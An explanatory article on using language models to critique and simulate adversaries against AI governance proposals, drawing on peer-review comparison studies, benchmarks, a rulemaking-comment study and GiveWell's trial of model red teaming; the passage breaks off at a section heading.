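# Language models as critics and simulated adversaries of AI governance and strategy proposals

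## Three ways to use a language model against a draft plan

People who draft plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use language models in three ways to find weaknesses in those plans while they can still be fixed. A *model critic* is a language model asked to find faults in a written plan. A *simulated adversary* is a model that acts as a rival state, leader or firm responding to the plan. In a *policy testbed*, several models play the roles in a simulation, and researchers change one rule and compare the outcomes. These uses descend from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own plan or system to find its weaknesses before others do, and from wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences under rules or an umpire.

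### How a model produces its answer

Developers build a language model in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail. In pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units. When the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections to make later outputs more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that need for hardware is one reason so many governance plans focus on chips and computing power ("compute").

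In post-training, developers may train the model further on a narrower set of examples, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. Much of a model's manner as a critic, such as how blunt it is or how readily it backs down, plausibly comes from this stage.

The prompt is the written request given to the model. It can be a single line or an entire draft treaty with instructions for attacking it, and it can assign the model a persona, such as "a Chinese trade official". The model must draw on its training for anything the prompt leaves out, and its training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. A model whose cutoff fell that summer was not trained on this news. Unless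 the user adds it to the prompt or the system can search the web, the model's objections to a US–China plan will rest on an outdated picture of relations between the two countries.

The same prompt can also produce different critiques, so a single run shows only one of several possible ones. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one by chance, which is called sampling. One different word early on can lead to a different list of objections. Users can often set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time. Even then, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, commercial services do not give fully repeatable answers. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models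 to give consistent answers every time* reports that one cause is the load on the server, which can alter the output.

### An invented agreement

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI governance proposal as any proposal that seeks the benefits of AI and reduces its risks by governing how people develop or deploy AI systems. Development includes inputs such as data and compute. The definition covers a company's internal safety policy as well as a statute or a treaty.

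The following example is invented, and no such agreement exists. Suppose that the United States and China sign a text with three articles:

- No developer in either country may carry out a training run of more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.
- Each government keeps a registry of advanced AI chips, with the owner and location of each, and shares it with the other.
- Inspectors from a joint body may visit any registered data centre on thirty days' notice.

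Real proposals use thresholds of this kind. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The invented cap of 10^27 operations is ten times higher. If one chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 4.3 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a run at the cap would occupy about 230,000 chips for 100 days, or 77,000 for 300 days.

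The plan's politics are much further from reality than its arithmetic. After the September summit, President Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. By November he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The dialogue between the United States and China is more modest. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its topics as best practices for testing advanced models, human control, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

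### Critic, adversary and testbed on the same text

A critic reads the three articles and returns a list of objections, each of which is one criticism of one specific part of the plan. A competent critic of the invented text might object that the first article leaves unclear whether post-training counts towards the cap. This would be a serious gap, because Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. SB 1047 addressed this problem by also covering any model that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Another objection might concern distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", giving it much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. A third might be that inspectors can visit only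 registered data centres, so they could not inspect a secret one.

A reader can check objections like these against the text, for example by looking for any mention of post-training in the first article. The critic cannot establish how much a gap would matter once the agreement was in force. A short list of objections also does not prove that the draft is sound, since another run, another model or a human expert might have found more. Finding out how often such objections are good requires experiments, and most of those so far come from scientific peer review.

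A model used as a simulated adversary is given a position and a goal, and has to return a course of action. The prompt might make it the adviser to a government that has signed the agreement but wants to train a system at three times the cap without being detected. On the figures above, the training run needs about 690,000 chips for 100 days, which would be hard to hide, or 230,000 for 300 days, which would be somewhat easier. The model might return a plan in which the government buys chips through companies in other countries before the registry opens, spreads them over several unregistered sites, and uses the thirty days' notice to clear suspicious work out of the registered ones.

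Each of these weaknesses could have appeared on the critic's list as a separate item. The adversary's contribution is to join them into a sequence with costs and dates. It can also answer back. If the drafters cut the notice period to two days, they can put the new text to the model and see which part of the scheme changes. With several sides, several moves and an umpire to settle the results, the exercise becomes a wargame. (Whether models that play governments in such games escalate too readily has become a research question of its own.)

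If a model's cheating plan survives inspection by people who know the chip trade, it shows that the draft leaves a way to cheat. The plan is not evidence that Beijing or Washington would cheat that way, because the prompt told the model to cheat. Learning about a real signatory's intentions requires fidelity, which a clever plan does not establish. Fidelity means that the simulated actor's choices closely match those of the real actor or of human players in the same position.

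A policy testbed simulates how actors might respond to a plan, without instructing any of them to cheat. Researchers might set up two governments, six firms and an inspectorate, each played by a model with its own persona, budget and information. In each round the actors choose whether to train, report, conceal or inspect, while an ordinary program tracks the chips and the inspectors' findings. The researchers run the simulation with thirty days' notice of inspections, run it again with two days' notice and everything else unchanged, and compare how often actors break the cap.

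Because the answers vary, researchers can learn very little from one run of each version. Suppose a violation occurs in 6 of 20 runs under the long notice period and in 3 of 20 under the short one. If the true rate were the same under both rules, a gap at least that large would still appear in roughly a third of such comparisons, so the researchers would need many more runs before they could attribute the drop to the shorter notice period.

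Running the simulation more times reduces only the error due to chance. More runs can establish that the shorter notice period lowers violations in this simulation, with these models and prompts. They can also reveal a side effect that nobody considered when drafting the rule, such as firms no longer registering their chips because they face surprise visits. But a violation rate of 30 per cent among simulated governments is not a forecast for real ones. Comparing two versions of a rule also doesn't remove every error they share. If no simulated official ever considers bribing an inspector, both versions will seem equally safe against bribery.

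### What people do without models

The usual way to test a plan is to send it to people who know the subject. The *International AI Safety Report* does this on a large scale. External specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel with representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to adopt. More than 100 experts took part in the 2026 edition. Few people writing a policy memo can get that much help. The report also summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so its reviewers could compare many of its statements with published studies. Reviewers of an untried treaty have much less to compare it with.

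As SB 1047 neared its final votes in 2024, Neil Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* announced an initiative to attack AI bills the way testers attack AI systems. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that a faulty law is harder to repair than faulty software. His method comes from public choice theory, which studies the incentives of officials. The tester asks what each person with power under the law would gain by stretching it.

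He worked through two scenarios. In the first, set in 2030, a faulty software update cripples computers across California and causes $400 million in damage. An AI model had helped check the code. The bill's threshold for this type of harm was $500 million, but the bill also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", and an ambitious prosecutor would start with that clause. The prosecutor would pursue the model's developer, which has the most money, search the safety documents that the bill required it to file, and offer the accident itself as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. In the second, which involves no accident, an official who wants to stop AI development investigates each safety protocol as it arrives, and perhaps obtains an injunction against training until the investigation ends.

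Chilson openly opposed the bill, and parts of his analysis reflect that. For example, he gives no calculation for his estimate that the law would delay new models by three to six months. His scenarios are more useful than his estimates because they are tied to particular phrases that a drafter could rewrite. Both scenarios also in effect simulate an adversary, but they draw on a lawyer's experience of FTC enforcement, while a model would have only its training text and its prompt.

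In the CSET study, Narayanan and colleagues instead look for the conditions a plan needs to work. They first break a proposal down into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then compare the parts, asking which risks matter, who should have primary oversight, whether the actors named in the proposal can do the tasks it gives them, and whether the tools would achieve the aims. They treat each answer that the proposal takes for granted as an assumption.

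They applied this to five American proposals, from OpenAI, civil society groups, a group of scholars, the California legislature (SB 1047) and four US senators. Four assumed that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems, although research has found that auditors' lack of independence and poorly scoped standards hamper such audits. All five relied on some form of information sharing between developers, users and government. Only SB 1047 assumed that developers can shut a model down completely.

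The same procedure works on the invented agreement, which depends on four assumptions: that the number of operations used in training is a fair proxy for danger, that enough qualified inspectors exist, that a registry can keep up with chips as owners resell and move them, and that both governments will accept equal limits. In an appendix, Narayanan and colleagues sort assumptions into factual, capacity, mechanism and normative ones, and these four would serve as an example of each. The method deliberately does not judge a proposal's merit. It identifies assumptions for policymakers to examine, but someone else has to check them, for example by finding out whether the inspectors exist.

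### No answer key

All these methods, with or without a model, produce objections, and someone then has to decide which are right. In mathematics and programming, this is often easy. Bengio and colleagues describe a form of post-training that rewards a model for correct answers in these fields, and report marked progress where each step of the reasoning can be verified. But when a plan is for a situation that has never arisen, there is no known answer to check an objection against.

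Chilson's prediction about how prosecutors would behave under SB 1047, for example, was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to a 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. California later passed SB 53, but that law is narrower, and experience with it will not show what would have happened under SB 1047's wording.

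Adopting a plan would not always show whether an objection to it was correct, either. Suppose the invented agreement came into force and ten years passed without a known violation. The objection about secret data centres may have been mistaken, it may have been correct and led inspectors to close the gap, or a secret data centre may still be running.

Drafters also can't simply wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Researchers who study model critics therefore use substitutes. They ask experts to rate the objections, count how many match those of human reviewers, or check whether authors changed their text in response. Each of these measures what people think of an objection, which is related to whether it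 is true, but people can misjudge that, especially when the objection is well written. The remaining option is a backtest, which tries the model on past cases whose outcomes are already known. Those outcomes provide a rough answer key, but the model may have read it during training.

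## How model objections compare with those of experts

An expert who rates an objection has to judge several properties, and a model critic can do well on one and badly on another. An objection is correct if the problem it describes exists, and significant if fixing that problem would make the plan meaningfully better. It has evidence if it includes support that a reader can check, such as a quotation from the draft. It is novel if the drafters have not heard it before. Depth is the hardest to define. A deep objection may explain why a fault would make the plan fail, or it may attack the plan's central premises instead of its details.

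The invented US–China agreement caps training runs, sets up a shared chip registry and allows inspections on thirty days' notice. The objection that nothing obliges the governments to share their registries would be very significant if correct, but the second article requires it. The complaint that the text sets no file format for the registry is correct but hardly matters. The objection that a secret data centre would escape inspection is both correct and significant, but any arms control specialist would have thought of it already. The drafters are less likely to have considered that the registry gives each government a list of the other's computing sites to sabotage. That objection might be the most useful on the list even if a critic stated it in one line, without evidence or explanation.

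### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 objections

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) is a large comparison of this kind. It covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the publisher had released the original peer reviews and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript. The researchers split the human reviews into single objections, keeping at most three reviewers per paper.

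Three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) then reviewed the same manuscripts. Each ran as an agent that could open files, run code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The prompt set a limit of five objections per paper and required a main claim and supporting quotations for each. Forty-five scientists from the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 objections from humans and models.

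A scientist first decided whether an objection was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist then judged whether its evidence was sufficient. This order avoided asking how important a non-existent problem was. An objection passed in full if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, based on the overall quality of the reviews.

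| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct objections tended to matter more. Overall, GPT-5.2 led the reviewer by 60.0 per cent to 48.2 per cent (p = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from the reviewer.

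These percentages describe individual objections, not whole reviews. Human reviews contained 8.8 objections on average and model reviews 4.2. Across the study, the scientists gave full passes to 544 objections from top-rated humans and 259 from GPT-5.2, so the best human reviewer made about twice as many good objections, along with more weak ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6 per cent of papers, and that each of the other two models did so on just under a third.

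Some of the models' advantage may also come from the set-up. The prompt required quotations, which probably raised the models' evidence scores, while the human reviewers had written for journals without that instruction. The papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, so the models' training data may have included some of the published versions or the released reviews. Blocking the publishers' websites does not rule this out.

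Two scientists independently rated the objections to 27 of the papers. They agreed on correctness 86 per cent of the time and on evidence 88 per cent, but on significance only 60 per cent. The models' advantage over the best humans was clearest on significance, where the raters agreed least.

### What the models added and what they got wrong

To find out whether the models only repeated what humans had said, Kim and colleagues counted two objections as similar if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. Another model, GPT-5.4, did the matching, after agreeing with human labels on 92.7 per cent of 164 test pairs. About 26 per cent of the models' objections matched no human objection (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 35). Of these, 82 per cent were correct and 48 per cent passed in full, compared with 55 per cent of the objections that a human had also raised. Most of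 the unmatched objections therefore identified real problems, though somewhat less important ones. They were new only in that none of a paper's reviewers had mentioned them, and a specialist might have known about the problem and left it out.

A single model repeated about 27 per cent of a human reviewer's objections, while a second human repeated 26 per cent. The models resembled each other much more closely. When one reviewer's objections were paired with another's, 21 per cent of the pairs were similar if both reviewers were models and 3 per cent if both were human. The humans' longer lists exaggerate this gap, because they produce many more pairs that don't match. At these rates, two models' lists, which averaged about four objections each, would have three to four matches, and two humans' lists, which averaged about nine, would have two to three. Even so, the models' lists were largely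 the same, which matters to anyone who plans to use several models as a panel of critics.

Together, the three models criticised 83 per cent of the places that the humans criticised, but they made the same criticism in only 46 per cent of cases. They often objected to something else in the same paragraph.

The scientists' written comments help to explain the errors. From 260 comments on weaknesses, the researchers identified 16 recurring faults. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the objection irrelevant, because the collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally and nobody expects them to release it. Another 46 comments were about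 demands that were too harsh or outside a paper's scope.

In 37 comments, the complaint was that the model had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to details being lost when an agent runs out of room for the full text and summarises earlier material. This type of error should concern anyone who gives a model a long treaty with annexes, although it is also the easiest for a drafter to catch.

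The scientists praised the models mostly for laborious checking. Forty-five comments mentioned statistics and method, 28 mentioned reading the submitted code, and 15 mentioned contradictions between sections. GPT-5.2 compared an equation in one physics paper with the algorithm and the code, and found it unclear from the three which calculation the authors had run. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long.

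### A benchmark for later models

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into PeerReview Bench, an automatic test on 78 of the papers. *Precision* is the share of a model's objections that pass in full, according to a model acting as judge. *Recall* is the share of fully passing human objections that the model also raises. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

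| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 |

None of the newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat its predecessor on F1. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than GPT-5.2 but raised fewer objections, so it missed more of what the humans had found. This was partly because its instructions limited it to five objections. When the researchers raised the limit to fifteen, its recall rose to 42.3, its precision held at 95.5 and its F1 reached 58.6. A low limit on the number of objections may therefore make a model's criticism less thorough.

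The precision figures look too high. The automatic judge passed 89 per cent of GPT-5.2's objections, while the scientists passed 60 per cent on nearly the same papers. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the two figures were close, at 53 and 50 per cent. A judge that overrates some models but not others can distort a ranking, so the benchmark is weak evidence about which model is the better critic. Low recall is a less serious failing than it appears, because two human reviewers rarely raise the same objection.

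### Arguing well and choosing what to argue about

*Beyond Human-Likeness*, published in September 2026, rated depth, which the Nature-family study did not. Yang, Thelwall and He collected 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They had Gemma3-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, review the same papers. They then split the reviews into hundreds of thousands of separate weaknesses and questions and had a model label each one.

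One of their measures is the share of weaknesses that are higher-order, meaning that they concern a paper's ideas, contribution or awareness of its own limits rather than its facts and procedures. This share was 45.1 per cent for weaknesses raised by humans and 37.9 per cent for those raised by Gemma.

Another measure, argument depth, scores how fully a reviewer develops a point, using categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A critic of the invented agreement who says only that "thirty days' notice is too long" has made a bare claim and scores 1. Adding a fact, such as how quickly an operator can empty a data centre, raises the score to 2, and explaining why that fact would defeat an inspection raises it to 3. Support from a wider body of knowledge, such as the record of earlier inspection regimes, raises it to 4. Also addressing a counter-argument, perhaps that shorter notice would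 expose trade secrets, raises it to 5. Gemma averaged 1.75 and the humans 1.58. Both averages are low because most reviewers only assert their criticisms.

The questions followed a similar pattern. Gemma's questions were 13.5 percentage points more likely than human questions to call for authors to connect several parts of a study, and 5.6 points more likely to call for a causal or other deep explanation. Human questions were 5.9 points more likely to point towards a specific revision.

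Yang and colleagues also tested an expert prompt on 600 papers, telling Gemma to focus on the importance of the research problem, the fit between claims and evidence, alternative explanations and significance for the field. The share of higher-order weaknesses rose from 37.7 to 40.6 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for humans on the same papers. Argument depth, already above the human level, rose from 1.77 to 2.96. The share of questions that guided revision fell from 36.4 to 30.7 per cent, further below the human figure of 43.7. The prompt mainly amplified the model's existing tendencies. It made the criticism sound more expert, but the weaknesses it raised were only slightly closer to those that experts choose.

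These results are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. In the main analysis, Gemma also labelled the reviews, including its own. When human auditors checked whether a criticism contained explicit reasoning, they agreed with Gemma's label only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for another model, Qwen3-32B. Still, most of the main differences kept their direction when Qwen did the labelling or the reviewing. The researchers did not test a frontier model or check whether the criticisms were correct.

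Models raised more significant objections than the best humans in one study and fewer higher-order ones in the other. Differences between the models may partly explain this, since they varied greatly in ability and three of them had tools. The studies also measured different things. A procedural objection, such as one to how researchers split their data, can invalidate a whole paper, while a higher-order objection to the paper's framing may change nothing. Likewise, an error in how a governance plan counts training operations could do more damage than a debatable premise in its preamble.

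Models also distribute their criticism across topics differently from human reviewers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 machine-learning papers and sorted each weakness they raised by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the humans did, by 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 15.0 for GPT-5.4. Several devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether others could repeat the work from its description. GPT-4.1-mini exceeded the human share by 13.1 points and GPT-5-mini by 10.0. The models wrote between 194 and 516 words per review, compared with a human average of 155.

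Every model received the same list of topics, which prompted it at least to consider clarity. Models may still have overlooked unclear writing because a convoluted page takes them no visible effort to read, while a tired human reviewer notices it at once. This gap matters more for policy than for science because an ambiguous phrase in a law can change who is liable, as Neil Chilson's attack on the words "of comparable severity" in SB 1047 showed. Li and colleagues measured clarity of presentation in papers, so models may not be equally inattentive to legal ambiguity. But a drafter can easily add a separate request to list every term that two parties could read differently.

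### Experts and models disagree about novelty

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, give drafters reason to be wary of using another model to pick out the original objections from a list of fifty. They studied research questions rather than objections. They reconstructed the questions pursued in recent, well-cited computer science papers, then gave models the earlier work behind each paper and asked for five new questions.

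In each of 50 cases, two human experts and two model judges compared GPT-5.5's best question out of five with the question behind the real paper, and chose the less obvious one. The experts judged blind, and one chose the real paper's question in 78 per cent of cases and the other in 56 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52 per cent. The experts agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, but an expert and a model agreed in only 22 to 40 per cent.

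The experts complained that many of the generated questions copied the form of a research gap but stayed too close to a single source. A simple measure of textual similarity did not detect this; the human questions were closer in wording and meaning to the earlier papers. Asking a model directly worked better. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to score how tightly each question was bound to its source, it rated the human questions as broader than those of every model tested. Fifty cases and two experts are a small sample, and the reference questions came from successful papers. Still, a drafter who uses a model to sort objections would probably do better to ask it whether each objection applies only to the clause in question, or whether it already appears in a given list, than to ask how original it is.

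*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 commented on the novelty of research about eleven times less often than human reviewers did. Li, Qin and Sheng also tested Gemini on 246 information systems articles and found its reflections consistent but "hardly insightful".

### Tests of models from mid to late 2026

Experimenters can make up for the lack of an answer key by planting errors themselves. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in papers. Without high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 found 60 of them in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 found 66 in June. With it, GPT-5.5 found 71. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 found 59 in March, while Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking, found 52 in June. Planted errors give a clear test of whether a critic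 notices a known fault, but they cannot show whether it would recognise that a plan rests on a mistaken idea, which is harder to insert into a text and to score.

Work on the newest models has concentrated on their verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports how successive models ranked about two dozen papers relative to others. The median placing was the 55th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February), the 45th for Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September) and the 58th for GPT-6 Astra. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated 150 papers. Four gave at least a weak acceptance to 80 to 99 per cent of the papers, and the other two to 7 to 17 per cent. The rank correlation between any two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation.

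A drafter should therefore give little weight to a model's overall verdict on a plan, since another model, or next month's version of the same one, may well give a different one. These results don't show whether the objections have improved, because models can find the same faults and weigh them differently. Human verdicts are unstable too. Kim and colleagues recall that when a major machine-learning conference sent some submissions to two committees, each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

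### From scientific papers to governance plans

Whether these findings apply to AI governance plans depends on how closely reviewing a plan resembles reviewing a paper. The two tasks differ in at least four ways.

Scientists in a subfield share standards for what counts as enough data or an acceptable method, but they still agreed on the significance of an objection only 60 per cent of the time. People who assess AI governance plans often disagree about the goal itself. Someone who thinks a training cap would give China an advantage and someone who thinks the cap is too loose will rank the same objections in nearly opposite orders. The models did worst with unwritten norms, which policy also has. Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because neither side would sign a precise version. A model may report this as a drafting error, much as GPT-5.2 reported the normal practice at CERN as a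 failure of reproducibility.

Claims about a paper are also easier to check than predictions. The expert who rejected the air pollution objection could point to line numbers. An objection that the invented agreement fails to define a training run can be settled in the same way, so the evidence from peer review applies fairly well to it. The models' skill at finding contradictions between sections probably carries over too. But nothing in the text can confirm that firms would stop registering chips, because that is a claim about future behaviour. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) gives some reason for caution about such predictions. It tested models on policy evaluation with cases from published economics and social science, and found that they failed systematically when the true result was counter-intuitive, which is when a drafter most needs a critic.

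A model that reviews a physics paper was probably trained on thousands of related ones, but much of the knowledge that bears on a US–China agreement is classified, known only to a few officials or newer than the training cutoff. Drafters can add documents to the prompt, but only those they have. All 82 papers in the Nature-family study were also later published in selective journals, so the ratings provide little evidence of how well models recognise a proposal that nobody should pursue.

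Grant applications are a little closer to plans, since they describe work that nobody has done yet. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores from Gemma 3 27b correlated only weakly with reviewers' scores (0.26), but the model is small and the comparison is again of verdicts rather than objections. Research on where to donate money is closer still, and the charity evaluator GiveWell has tried using models to critique it.

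The largest difference is political feasibility. A journal reviewer doesn't have to ask whether anyone will block a paper's conclusions, but a technically sound governance plan can fail because one government refuses to sign it. An objection would not score higher on any of the ratings described so far for identifying who would resist a plan and why.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with a comparison on actual policy texts. When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, it must invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. The researchers gathered 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, asked models how proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with the comments.

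Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched real comments. In the Nature-family study, 74 per cent of the models' objections had a human counterpart, but the two projects matched texts differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. An unmatched point may also be a good one that no commenter thought of. Spangher and colleagues also found a difference in quality. The models criticised proposals in general terms, with fewer citations and technical details than the human commenters and no arguments from experience. About 30 per cent of the commenters had specialised knowledge, and agencies sometimes copied commenters' wording into the final rule.

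The models' feedback was also skewed towards certain groups, agreeing with up to 68 per cent of the claims made by government commenters but as little as 26 per cent of those made by labour unions. Assigning personas to the models did not remove the skew. The percentages will not carry over to an AI treaty, because US rulemaking is a domestic process with established procedures and the commenters were members of the public and organisations rather than a panel of experts. The lower agreement with unions is still a problem for anyone assessing feasibility, because unions and other groups outside government are often the ones that organise against a rule, and a drafter needs to know their objections before that happens.

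## A charity evaluator's trial of model critics

GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health programmes. Its staff spend more than 70,000 hours a year on the research behind these grants and estimate each programme's benefit per dollar in spreadsheets called cost-effectiveness models. From May to September 2025, they asked language models to criticise this research. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the procedure, the best objections and the staff's opinion of the rest. The staff wanted objections that might change their estimate of a programme's value, and therefore where the money went. Drafters of a governance plan also need objections that might change their decisions.

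GiveWell had already red-teamed its work without models. Clark (2025), in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, reports that a 2023 exercise on its four top charities found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. Staff thought these could add $5 million to $40 million in grants for 2024 and remove a similar amount, out of a total of about $325 million. GiveWell does not have enough staff to examine every grant this closely, so it wanted to know whether models could do some of the work.

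### From thirty objections to fifteen

At first, GiveWell's staff gave a model a published report and asked for criticism. Many objections repeated points already in the report, raised academic issues that made no difference to the estimates, or exaggerated speculative risks. After trial and error, and advice from people with more experience with the tools, the staff settled on a longer procedure.

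ChatGPT 5 Pro's Deep Research mode, which searches for sources and writes a report on them, first produced a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic research on a programme. The staff then added GiveWell's published report and internal material, such as grant approval documents and transcripts of calls with experts.

A model then received all of this with detailed instructions. It had to write 20 to 30 objections without filtering them, check whether each was already in the report, assess how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and select the top 15 for novelty and impact. The prompt listed categories to consider, including weak evidence, implementation problems and overlooked factors. The prompt also included questions meant to elicit less obvious ideas, such as what someone from the target community would say about why the programme won't work, according to GiveWell's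 forum post on the trial.

Finally, the researchers responsible for the programme read the list and picked out the objections worth investigating. Collecting the documents and running the prompts took about 15 minutes, and their review took about an hour.

The staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful. They did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so they do not know which helped and which may have done harm.

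### Seventeen objections worth investigating

About 85 per cent of the objections were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on a misunderstanding. The table shows how many objections GiveWell describes as worth a further look, and how many of those its staff had not considered.

| Programme | Objections generated | Worth investigating | New to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
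| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria chemoprevention (preventive drugs for children) | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 17 | 6 |

Excluding chemoprevention, 14 of about 85 objections (16 per cent) were worth investigating, which fits GiveWell's overall figure of about 15 per cent. Only 6 of the roughly 85 (7 per cent) were both worth investigating and new.

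The malnutrition objection was probably the best of the six. Programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again at discharge. A child's weight varies with hydration and measurement error, so some children would have weighed more the second time even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimates, although its model also leaves out some benefits of treatment, such as antibiotics.

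One syphilis objection was about false positives from rapid tests. In a district where 2 per cent of pregnant women have syphilis, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy women gives more than two false alarms for every true case. GiveWell had not modelled the effect of false positives in places where the disease is rare. For bed nets, the new objection was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to the nets.

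One objection was that the malaria vaccines might work less well against parasite strains that differ from the one they target. GiveWell found some support for this in Neafsey and colleagues (2015), who estimated one-year efficacy at 50 per cent against matching parasites and 33 per cent against others. GiveWell had not seen malaria experts raise the issue as a major concern, but planned to follow it up.

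The staff already knew about the other 11 problems, but the documents they gave the models did not mention them. For chemoprevention, another GiveWell team was spending several weeks on a human-led review at the same time, and the models independently raised some of the same concerns about monitoring. GiveWell takes this as evidence that models can find real problems. (A forum commenter asked whether the models might have read about the 11 problems in training, and GiveWell replied that they were not in its public writings on those topics either.)

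Whether an objection is new also depends on the reader. These reviewers had worked on the programmes for years, while a newcomer might have learned something from all 17. A small team drafting its first compute treaty is more like the newcomer, so the figure of 6 may understate what it would gain from the same list.

### Real problems with invented evidence

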